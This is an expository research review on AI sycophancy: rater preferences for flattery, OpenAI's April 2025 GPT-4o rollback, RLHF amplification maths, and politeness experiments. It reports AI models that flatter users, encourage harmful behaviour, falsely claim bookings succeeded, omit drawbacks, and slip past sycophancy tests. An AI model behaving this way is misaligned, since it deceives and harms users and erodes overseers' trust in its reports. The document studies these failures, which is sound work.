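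This choice is useful because it could have consequences, though the odds were small. Participants who enjoyed the flattery but were embarrassed to admit it should have rated the chatbot lower and then asked to keep it. Instead, participants' choices moved in the same direction as their ratings, so the experiment shows no sign that they secretly wanted more flattery.

However, the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, so the result doesn't show that people would be happy with a much less sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already provide about as much validation as users want. They sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, including leading ones available in September 2026. Every model raised more points in favor of the option the user was leaning toward than against it.

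Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed in sycophancy. One had no special instructions, an "objective" one put accuracy before agreement, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. Two hundred people each discussed policy questions, such as the four-day week, with one version, and another 198 each used one to get feedback on emails they had written.

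Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the version with no instructions. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the version with no instructions. Each version had only about 50 users per study, so the studies could have missed a modest advantage. The versions differed far more in accuracy when a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer to a factual question. The objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the version with no instructions 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

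Participants never saw those accuracy scores, and there is no correct answer on the four-day week, so rating an assistant lower for arguing about it isn't the same as rejecting the truth. The two studies are still consistent with the *Science* experiments. People rate an assistant lower for opposing them, but once it is about as agreeable as current products, making it more agreeable gains little or nothing.

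### Enthusiasm and fawning

Flattery also includes several behaviours, which people may like to different degrees. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, built a questionnaire to separate them. In the first of their four studies, 291 people read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot on 30 statements. The researchers used a second study of 291 people to cut the list to eight statements in three groups, and confirmed the grouping on new conversations in a third study of 295 people. In the fourth, AI models applied the scale to 838 conversations and reliably distinguished chatbots instructed to flatter from those instructed to challenge, but this does not show what people like.

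Uncritical agreement means supporting the user's view without disagreeing or questioning assumptions. Obsequiousness covers excessive flattery, eagerness to please and attempts to win the user's favor. Excitement means seeming enthusiastic about the conversation. The table shows how these ratings correlated with other opinions of the chatbot in the second and third studies.

| Opinion of the chatbot | Uncritical agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement |
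|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.26, −0.34 | 0.24, 0.25 |
| Quality of information | −0.08, 0.00 | −0.27, −0.33 | 0.26, 0.26 |
| Intention to use | 0.01, 0.07 | −0.18, −0.23 | 0.29, 0.32 |
| Empathy | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.09, −0.06 | 0.45, 0.45 |

On this evidence, raters have mixed reactions to flattery. They thought well of chatbots that seemed enthusiastic and poorly of those that seemed to fawn. Agreement made a chatbot seem more empathetic but no more trustworthy.

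The correlations are weaker evidence than the experiments because the same person supplied both ratings. Someone who disliked a chatbot for any reason could call its flattery "excessive", a word that already expresses disapproval. Enthusiasm might also accompany good ratings without causing them. When Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned a warm tone, it had no significant overall effect on participants' ratings of quality or their willingness to use the chatbot again.

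Misreporting is also easier to suspect here, because disapproving of a flatterer is the respectable response and some participants may have exaggerated their distaste. But their distaste may also have been sincere, since they were judging a chatbot that flattered somebody else. Rehani and colleagues point out that people may not notice sycophancy toward themselves, because agreement seems appropriate when they already believe they are right.

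This somewhat supports having a third party judge the answers, but the instructions to that person could matter. In the first two *Science* experiments, participants read about someone else's conflict, but Cheng and colleagues told them to imagine it was their own, and they preferred the reply that took that person's side. An instruction like that may introduce the partiality that an outside rater would otherwise lack.

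### What people say they want

Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people describing the assistant they want mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. The choices people make seem to differ from this stated preference.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 228 people what support they would want with a personal problem, either from an AI system or from someone close to them. People wanted practical advice equally from both, but they wanted understanding and validation much more from the person, by 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations respectively. The researchers also had 500 people hold short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one as the chatbot they would most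 like to keep talking to.

All three chatbots had the same instructions on tone, and the neutral one provides a comparison that the *Science* experiments lacked. The published test statistic implies that the other two received 125 and 102 of the 500 votes. If people choosing between only two chatbots split in the same proportions, they would choose the sycophantic chatbot over the runner-up 69% of the time. That is a lead of 0.78 in the Bradley–Terry formula, more than three times the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature of an answer. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because these chatbots maintained their style for a whole conversation.

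People who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say that it gave the most objective advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic chatbot scored higher than the neutral one on emotional support and validation, but not detectably higher on practical advice. Participants seem to have reported a specific benefit that they really felt, since politeness alone would probably have raised all their ratings.

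One explanation for why people say they want honesty but choose flattering answers is that some of them don't recognise the flattery. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Someone who asks for an unbiased assistant and then picks a sycophantic one may therefore sincerely believe they chose an unbiased one.

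The other explanation is that people overstate how much they value honesty. Hardly anyone wants to tell a researcher that they would rather hear something nice. In Stocké's terms, the two answers differ greatly in desirability, so people may misreport more in the survey about values than in their ratings.

This complicates a proposal in *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should align AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws. According to the paper, users say they value honesty but reward the opposite in the moment, so progress on honesty has come from working against their immediate approval. A developer who followed this advice might replace a fairly candid measure of what people like with a less candid measure of what they think they ought to like. The assistant could still be better as a result, because people who overstate how much they value honesty can still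 benefit from it.

### Whether sincere liking is the larger problem

One argument that the preference for flattery is sincere is that these participants had little reason to fake it. Most were anonymous to the researchers, and they had no reason to please the chatbot unless they felt some courtesy toward the software. They still rated approval above disapproval, and a majority chose a sycophantic chatbot over a neutral one. Greater privacy would not remove a preference that people express when they have so little to hide. The appeal also lasted. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it. These users also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral chatbot, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale.

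None of these researchers varied the conditions under which people gave their ratings. Their experiments show that people like agreement when the pressure to misreport is low, but not how much misreporting adds to that apparent preference when a rater works for a vendor that checks the labels. Raters also often compare two fairly agreeable answers, and neither Conlon and Schwardmann nor Naveed and Fain found that people preferred more agreement in that range. If paid raters still pick the more agreeable answer, the reason could be courtesy or a guess about what the developer wants.

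The reply is strongest for small differences in warmth or praise, where there is little evidence of sincere liking. It is much weaker when only one answer tells users that they are wrong. In experiments, people consistently prefer the other answer, and sycophancy can do the most damage in these cases. Even with perfectly private labelling, a developer should still expect raters to mark down many of the corrections that users need.

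## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and how training enlarges a small bias

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-known case of an assistant becoming more sycophantic after its developer added users' ratings to the rewards it trained on. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

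The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It told someone who had jokingly proposed opening a cafe for soggy cereal that the idea "has potential". That example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

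### The added reward

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correct answers, safe answers and answers that users like, and the weight it gives each one affects how the model behaves. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model handled memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

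An added reward can have this effect even if it carries much less weight than the primary one. In an invented example, the primary reward is 0.2 higher for a frank answer than for a flattering one, and the thumbs reward is 0.6 higher for the flattering answer. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the frank answer leads overall by 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.12. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer leads by 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the model can shift towards flattery even though the primary reward is still higher for the frank answer.

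Most of the tests before release looked good. OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of prompts, but none of the tests it used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users, and people seemed to like it. Some of the experts who test each model by hand said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the A/B results, and later called this the wrong decision.

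The two accounts differ on how specific the experts' warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users. Three employees told the reporters the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

Misreporting is an unlikely explanation for the A/B results. Four employees told the reporters that people who had the new version were also more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, which few people would do out of politeness. OpenAI's most vocal users complained almost immediately after the full release, but they were not a random sample, so their complaints don't show that the people in the A/B tests had been insincere or had changed their minds.

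In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users adjust ChatGPT's personality. In the second, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, take hands-on testing more seriously, let volunteers try some models early, and block a release over bad behaviour even when the A/B tests look good. The promise to block releases seems the most useful. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction might not have helped much, since daily return is already a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up and also favoured the sycophantic version.

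OpenAI has not disclosed how much the thumbs data contributed. Neither post gives the weight of the new reward, the number of ratings behind it, or the method that turned ratings into a score. To measure its contribution, OpenAI would have to train the same model with every change except the thumbs reward, and it has not published such a comparison. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff who examined the update concluded they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked, but the article gives no figures either.

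OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Those updates included the March version that OpenAI restored. If the thumbs reward was new in April, something else must have made the March version sycophantic. But the first post describes thumbs ratings as an established part of how OpenAI teaches its models, so it is unclear what was new in April.

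Legal proceedings may reveal more. Forty-two state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on sycophancy and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Eight states sued in October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the complaints cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users and make them dependent. No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

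### How optimisation enlarges a gap

OpenAI wrote that user feedback had likely amplified the shift toward agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the conditions under which training does this. Take a single request. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, p(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. Training looks for the p that maximises

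average of r(y) − β × average of ln(p(y)/p₀(y))

with both averages taken over the trained model's answers. As before, β penalises distance from the starting model, which the second average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the reciprocal, the strength of optimisation.)

Now imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another. If p is already the best choice, no such move can raise the total, so every answer must be worth the same at the margin:

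r(y) − β ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) = the same constant for every y

Solving for p gives

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by 1, its relative probability grows by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1, and by a factor of about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

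The effect on agreement follows in two steps. Let A(y) be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, write w(y) for exp(r(y)/β), and let E₀ stand for an average over the starting model's answers. The rate of agreement is E₀[A] before training and E₀[A·w]/E₀[w] after it, because Z equals E₀[w]. Subtracting one from the other gives

change = (E₀[A·w] − E₀[A] × E₀[w]) / E₀[w] = Cov₀(A, w) / E₀[w]

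The numerator is the covariance between agreement and the exponentiated reward, w. Training therefore makes the assistant agree more often if and only if, among the answers it already gives, those that agree have a higher average w than those that don't.

If q is the starting rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the average w of agreeing and non-agreeing answers, the same change equals

q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) / E₀[w]

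When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, which leads to the simpler first-order version:

change ≈ Cov₀(A, r)/β = q(1 − q) × (gap in average reward)/β

Only average rewards matter when optimisation is weak, but when it is strong, a few answers with exceptional rewards can dominate m₁ or m₀. Training could therefore increase flattery even if corrections score higher on average, because a handful of flattering answers score extremely well.

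### From 30% agreement to 94%

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preferred answer in HH-RLHF was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this ratio corresponds to a reward gap of ln(35.5/24.9), or about 0.355. Suppose the starting model agrees with the user in 30% of its answers, so the odds of agreement are 30 to 70. Training multiplies those odds by exp(0.355/β).

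| β | Odds multiplied by | Agreement after training | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 38% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2.03 | 47% | 45% |
| 0.1 | about 35 | 94% | over 100% |

The first-order version is accurate for small changes but not for large ones. The last row also shows that an assistant can agree far more consistently than the raters who trained it preferred agreement. The raters chose the more agreeable answer in 59% of the pairs that weren't ties, but after training the assistant agrees 94% of the time.

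A few dishonest labels can therefore reverse the direction of training when raters are nearly split. If 47.5% of raters privately prefer the agreeing answer and another 5% of all raters choose it out of politeness, the recorded share is 52.5%. With β at 0.1, training on honest labels would reduce agreement from 30% to 14%, while training on the recorded labels would raise it to 54%.

The examples rest on strong assumptions. The values of β are illustrative, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what corresponds to them in the April update. The calculation also assumes that the reward model learned the gap exactly and that training reached the best possible p. The most important assumption is that the answers differ only in agreement. If raters also valued accuracy, and this gave corrections an advantage of 0.5 whenever the user was wrong, the net gap in the first example would be −0.145. With β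 at 0.1, agreement with those users would fall from 30% to 9%.

The win rate can mislead too, because the reward gap depends on the average log-odds across pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. Suppose an agreeing answer wins 60% of the votes against each of nine corrections but only 1% against an outstanding tenth. It wins 54% of the votes overall, but the log-odds are +0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.60 in the tenth. The average is about −0.09, so weak optimisation would make the model agree slightly less.

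Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a mistake above a correction. They took factual questions and added a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Some of these results may arise because the reward models can't reliably identify the correct answer, so the figure doesn't measure how often human raters prefer agreement.

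The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the chosen answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less so on the others. The mathematics nearly guarantees this pattern, although the researchers had sorted the prompts using answers from a different model. The pattern also fits the mixed results Yang and colleagues got from preference training.

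Actual training can have a much smaller effect than the 94% example. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from AI judges. The judges' grading rules emphasised values chosen because they seemed likely to reward sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than under rules that played down those values.

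Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is β × ln(m₁/m₀), or 0.355 in the first example. The penalty cancels the gap whether raters misreported their judgements or sincerely liked agreement, so a developer would not need to know which. But the developer would need a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and a model under strong optimisation may find agreeable answers that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training.

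### Training on what users click

In user feedback, unlike most paid labelling, the person who judges the answer also wrote the request. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes the resulting assistant more sycophantic. Someone whose question contains a misconception will probably still hold it when rating the answer, while an independent rater may not. Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, but two other groups have trained models on user feedback, one from simulated users and one from real users.

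Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, published their work before the GPT-4o episode. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users whom other AI models simulated. There were four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage it.
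- When users asked for help with a booking and the booking tool failed, the model learned to claim success or to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

In the booking case, a user who believes the false confirmation and presses thumbs-up is making an honest mistake, not acting out of politeness or a liking for flattery, so a private rating form would not change the rating.

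In the first version of the therapy setting, every user rewarded encouragement. When Williams and colleagues reduced the share of such users to 2%, the model still learned to encourage them while treating the rest appropriately. Shapira and colleagues' formula helps explain why the majority's ratings did so little to prevent this. Training adjusts the probabilities of answers separately for each request, so if the model can tell from a conversation which kind of user it is talking to, ratings from the other 98% need not reduce the reward for flattering the minority.

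Standard sycophancy tests often failed to detect the change, and when only 2% of users were affected, the scores were the same as before training. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead.

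All the users in this experiment were simulated. They rewarded harmful answers because the researchers had instructed the simulators to do so, and the vulnerable users' backgrounds described them as gullible or dependent. The models were also small by today's standards. The experiment therefore shows what training does with exploitable feedback, but not how much of the feedback on a real product is exploitable.

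*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment Meta ran with real users. People using the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart to a message by holding a finger on it, and about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart, raising the share of messages with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough positive cases. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three were rewarded for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts.

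| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that got a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The rates of hearts come from a live test in which Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to a version and recorded reactions to at least a million prompts per version. The 28% increase is clear, but the 9.7% increase is less so, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent although one person can send many. Safety scores fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts.

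The models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new versions agreed with more false claims. The reward model gives some reason to worry, because it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones and tended to penalise appropriate refusals. A developer who relied on it alone would have had little protection against answers that were pleasant but false.

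### Who clicks, and when

The word "bye" spread because people often gave a heart to close a conversation on a warm note, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Users probably meant the heart for the whole conversation, but the reward model credited it to the last message. The model with the greatest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. Nobody had misreported a judgement, and there is no sign that users like a chatbot to cut them off.

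This is a selection problem. Unlike in misreporting, each recorded judgement is accurate, but the set of them is unrepresentative. Suppose 1,000 users receive a frank answer, another 1,000 receive a flattering one, and half of each group likes the answer it gets. If 2% of those who like the flattering answer press thumbs-up, but only 1% of those who like the frank one do, the flattering answer gets ten thumbs-up and the frank one five. All fifteen are sincere, but a reward model would learn from them that users like flattery twice as much.

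Privacy would not correct this, because no one is hiding anything. The developer needs to know how likely each kind of satisfied user is to click. Dividing each group's clicks by that probability gives the true number of satisfied users, which is 500 in both groups (10/0.02 and 5/0.01).

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, put the same idea into a training method for signals such as copying an answer. In their model,

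observed feedback = preference × action

where each term is 0 or 1. A copy appears in the data only if the user liked the answer and also acted on it. When no copy appears, the user may have disliked the answer or may have liked it and done nothing, as people usually do in casual conversation. Meta's data had the same ambiguity, since Han and colleagues labelled every message without a heart as a negative example.

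Wang and colleagues train one model to estimate whether a user likes an answer and another to estimate the chance that the user gives feedback. They use both to judge what a lack of feedback probably means. They prove that the method removes the bias if those estimates are right, but getting them right is hard. If 1% of users copy an answer, perhaps half of them liked it and 2% of those copied it, or perhaps a tenth liked it and 10% of those copied it. It is impossible to tell which from the copies alone. The method performed well on three public datasets, but Wang and colleagues had simulated who gave feedback, so the test doesn't show how well the method would estimate when real users give feedback.

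Data from Anthropic's Claude.ai show why this uncertainty matters. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example because the assistant confirmed a user's story of persecution or scripted their messages to a partner. In the feedback data, conversations with a moderate or severe potential for such harm had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. Users may have liked these conversations more, or people in emotional conversations may be especially likely to give feedback when they are pleased. The researchers similarly caution that trends over time may reflect changes in the mix of users who give feedback.

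Timing also affects these ratings. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". If they had pressed thumbs-up when they first read the draft, the rating would have been sincere but would not have reflected their later regret.

A developer could learn more by asking a random sample of users to rate a random sample of answers, including some from the middle of conversations, and asking some of those users to rate the answers again a week later. Comparing these ratings with voluntary clicks would show which users and which points in a conversation the clicks overrepresent. The developer would also have to track who ignored the request. The ratings would still reflect any sincere liking for flattery, and if the chatbot itself asked for them, users might rate answers more generously out of politeness, even if politeness had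 not affected their ratings before.

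## Whether people are polite to the computer they are rating

The idea that people are polite to software comes from experiments that Clifford Nass and colleagues ran at Stanford University in the early 1990s. They started from a familiar rule of manners, that people tend to judge someone more kindly when that person is the one asking. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) illustrates the rule with Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who used to ask people "How am I doing?" Most people would tell Koch that he was doing well, but they might be less kind if a pollster phoned that evening with the same question.

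### A tutor that praised itself

In the experiment, students sat one at a time at a computer that showed only text and buttons. It presented 20 facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and asked how much they already knew about each. It then gave them a 12-question test, marked it, and displayed praise for its own teaching with each result, which made it clear that a favorable rating would be the polite one. Every student saw the same facts and was told they had answered 8 of the 12 questions correctly.

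Half the students then used the same computer to rate the session, marking how well adjectives such as "competent" and "friendly" described it. The other half answered the same questions on a second, identical computer. With ten people in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the computer that had done the teaching and 4.5 on the other one. Answers on the first computer also varied less from person to person. Nass and colleagues had predicted this, because polite answers are more alike than candid ones.

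A fuller account that Nass, Moon and Carney published in 1999 included a third group of ten, who rated the tutor on paper. Reeves and Nass report that paper ratings were less favourable and more varied than ratings on the teaching computer. This result is harder to interpret, because switching from a screen to paper changes more than who is asking. In a further study, the computer taught students and praised its own teaching in a recorded human voice. Students were no more polite with speech than they had been with text, but they again gave higher ratings when the same voice on the same computer asked for them than when a different voice on another computer asked or when they answered on paper.

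One objection is that the students were being polite to the programmer. Reeves and Nass reply that nobody reported thinking of the programmer, and that students who used two computers assumed the same person had programmed both. Politeness to that person should have raised the ratings students gave on both machines.

The students, all daily computer users, also insisted that they would never change a rating to be polite to a computer. Reeves and Nass believed them and concluded that the reaction was automatic. But the denials are weak evidence, since few experienced computer users would want to tell a researcher that they had been polite to a machine.

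It may not matter much whether the students knew they were being generous. Someone who is generous without noticing believes the rating they give, as does someone who sincerely likes flattery. But the first person would have answered differently if another person or computer had asked, so changing the asker can correct the rating even when the rater is unaware of the bias.

### The replication

The first direct replication of the experiment was Heyselaar (2023), *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, which tested 132 people recruited through a Dutch university. CASA stands for "computers are social actors", Nass and colleagues' name for their theory. Heyselaar used the original scripts, kept the self-praise and put the second computer in the next room. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of people's answers, averaged over the adjectives.

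| | Same computer | Different computer |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, original (20 people) | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Average rating, replication (132 people) | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Spread, original | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Spread, replication | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The original difference was about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of experiment. In the replication it was −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.37 to +0.31. The replication therefore rules out an effect near the original size for this setup, but not a small one. If the true difference had been 0.2 standard deviations, a sample of this size would have detected it only about one time in five.

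Heyselaar's explanation is that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. In the early 1990s, few homes had internet access, and even experienced users mostly used computers to write documents and email, so a computer that taught them and commented on its own work was new to them. Later studies that found social reactions often used devices that were new at the time, such as a talking car-navigation system in 2005.

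The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Heyselaar did not measure how new the computer seemed to participants, and the earlier studies fit the theory partly because of how she classifies them. She counts robots as new in 2016 and as familiar in 2021. At least one result suggests that novelty is not enough to make people polite. Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002), in *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, had 25 people try out handheld computers or a smartphone. None of them had used a handheld computer before, yet they listed fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present than when it was absent.

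Heyselaar also suggests that participants, used to machines that share data over the internet, may have assumed that the first computer could see what they typed into the second, and so been polite to both. Both groups' average ratings were close to those of the polite group in the original experiment, which fits this explanation. This is weak evidence, since Dutch students in 2022 may simply have liked the tutor more than Stanford students did thirty years earlier. If the explanation is right, moving a rating form to another page will not make people more candid as long as they believe that both pages belong to the same system.

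The original result may also have been largely luck. With ten people per group, a difference has to exceed about 0.94 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If people are only modestly polite to the computer, an experiment that small can reach significance only by overestimating the effect. Later versions of the experiment from Nass's laboratory make pure chance a less likely explanation, but they don't show that the effect was as large as first reported.

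### Surveys with a face and a name

Survey researchers had a practical reason to doubt Nass's theory. They were moving sensitive questions from interviewers to computers because people seemed to admit more to a computer, and that advantage might disappear if a photograph or a friendly phrase made the computer seem like a person.

*Social Presence in Web Surveys*, by Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger, tested this in 2001 with 3,047 people who filled in a web questionnaire. The researchers randomly varied whether the pages showed a male researcher, a female researcher or only the study's logo. They also varied how personal the questionnaire was. The more personal version used the respondent's name and the first person, and repeated earlier answers back, for example "According to your responses, you exercise once daily".

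Respondents did not claim more virtues or admit fewer vices with the personal, more human-like version of the questionnaire, as they should have if they were trying to impress it. On a 16-item version of Crowne and Marlowe's scale, they averaged 7.87 with the impersonal version and 7.83 with the personal one. Of seven embarrassing things, such as using cocaine or missing church, they admitted to an average of 3.27 and 3.30 respectively. Reported voting did vary with the picture, but not as the theory predicted. The share who said they had voted was 55.3% among those who saw the man, 49.7% among those who saw the woman and 52.8% among those who saw the logo.

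Only attitudes to gender changed as expected. On a scale from 8 to 24, where higher scores are more feminist, the average was 18.19 with the woman's picture, 18.09 with the logo and 17.77 with the man's. Tourangeau and colleagues point out that even this may not have been politeness, because a picture of a woman can make people think of women without making them feel watched. A later paper by the same team covered automated telephone surveys as well as web surveys, and Heyselaar lists it among the studies that did not find the effect.

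Tourangeau and colleagues suspect that the laboratory setting explains some of the conflict. Students who know they are in an experiment may look for clues about its purpose, whereas people answering a survey at home believe someone wants their opinions. The difference matters for preference labels too, because paid raters know someone is studying their answers and ordinary users mostly don't think about it.

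However, the web survey tested a different bias. It asked respondents about their own lives, so it measured whether they wanted to look good when answering. Nass's students were rating the computer itself, so his experiment tested whether they would be polite to it. People can be unashamed to tell a computer that they skipped church and still find it awkward to tell a chatbot that it was no help.

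### From desktop tutors to chatbots

Chatbots converse much better than Nass's tutor did. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the classic experiments typically used a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, while current chatbots remember people and adapt to them. These features could make users more polite, but they could also make chatbots seem ordinary sooner, which on Heyselaar's account should make users less polite.

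The closest older test used Max, an animated character that could hold a conversation. In *Media Equation Revisited* (Hoffmann, Krämer and colleagues, 2009), 63 people talked to Max for ten minutes. Some then answered Max's own questions about the conversation, while others filled in a paper questionnaire, either facing Max or in another room. People rated Max more highly when Max asked than when they answered on paper in the same room. *Media Equation Revisited* ruled out the idea that participants were thinking of the programmer. But this comparison again changes both who asks and how people answer, and answering a character on a screen differs from writing on paper even if people aren't considering the character's feelings.

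No published experiment appears to have repeated this test with a present-day assistant, randomly varying whether the assistant or a separate page asks for the rating. Researchers disagree about what it would find. Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, accept Heyselaar's result for desktop computers but expect people to treat chatbots socially, because chatbots are still emerging. Their 327 student participants watched conversations in which someone sarcastically thanked a chatbot in a neutral voice. The participants tended to assume that the chatbot had noticed the sarcasm, although only they had seen the information that revealed it. But overestimating what a chatbot understands is very different from trying to spare its feelings. About 66% of these students also had extensive experience with chatbots already, so the technology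 was not new to most of them.

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified users' tone in 250,000 conversations and found it blunt in 81.5% of them, meaning terse, unsoftened commands. It was polite in 5.6% and deferential in 0.4%. This makes widespread courtesy in ratings less likely but doesn't rule it out, because people who give blunt commands can still be polite when they rate the response. Nass's students, who rated their computer tutor politely, would presumably not have said "please" to it either.

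### Thumbs buttons and "How did I do?"

A thumbs-up button under an answer puts little pressure on people to be polite, because the assistant does not mention it and ignoring it is not rude. Courtesy is therefore unlikely to explain most of the flattery in the thumbs data that OpenAI used in April 2025. An assistant that ends a conversation with "How did I do?" is much closer to Nass's same-computer condition, and one that first says it did a good job also reproduces the self-praise in that experiment. The risk of mistaking courtesy for approval would be greatest if a developer treated a typed "great, thanks" as a positive label, because people often say this just to end a conversation.

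Raters' politeness pushes an assistant toward flattery only if it raises the ratings of some answers more than others. If it raised every rating by the same amount, the developer's satisfaction figures would be too high, but the assistant's behaviour would not change.

Suppose that on a neutral page, a frank answer and a flattering one would each win approval from 50% of users. Suppose also that when the assistant itself asks for the rating, approval of the flattering answer rises to 60%, because its warmth makes users reluctant to disappoint the assistant, while approval of the frank answer stays at 50%. Psychologists would call this a small effect, about 0.2 standard deviations. But it would give the flattering answer a lead of about 0.41 in reward-model score, which strong optimisation could greatly enlarge. Heyselaar's replication was far too small to rule out an effect of this size.

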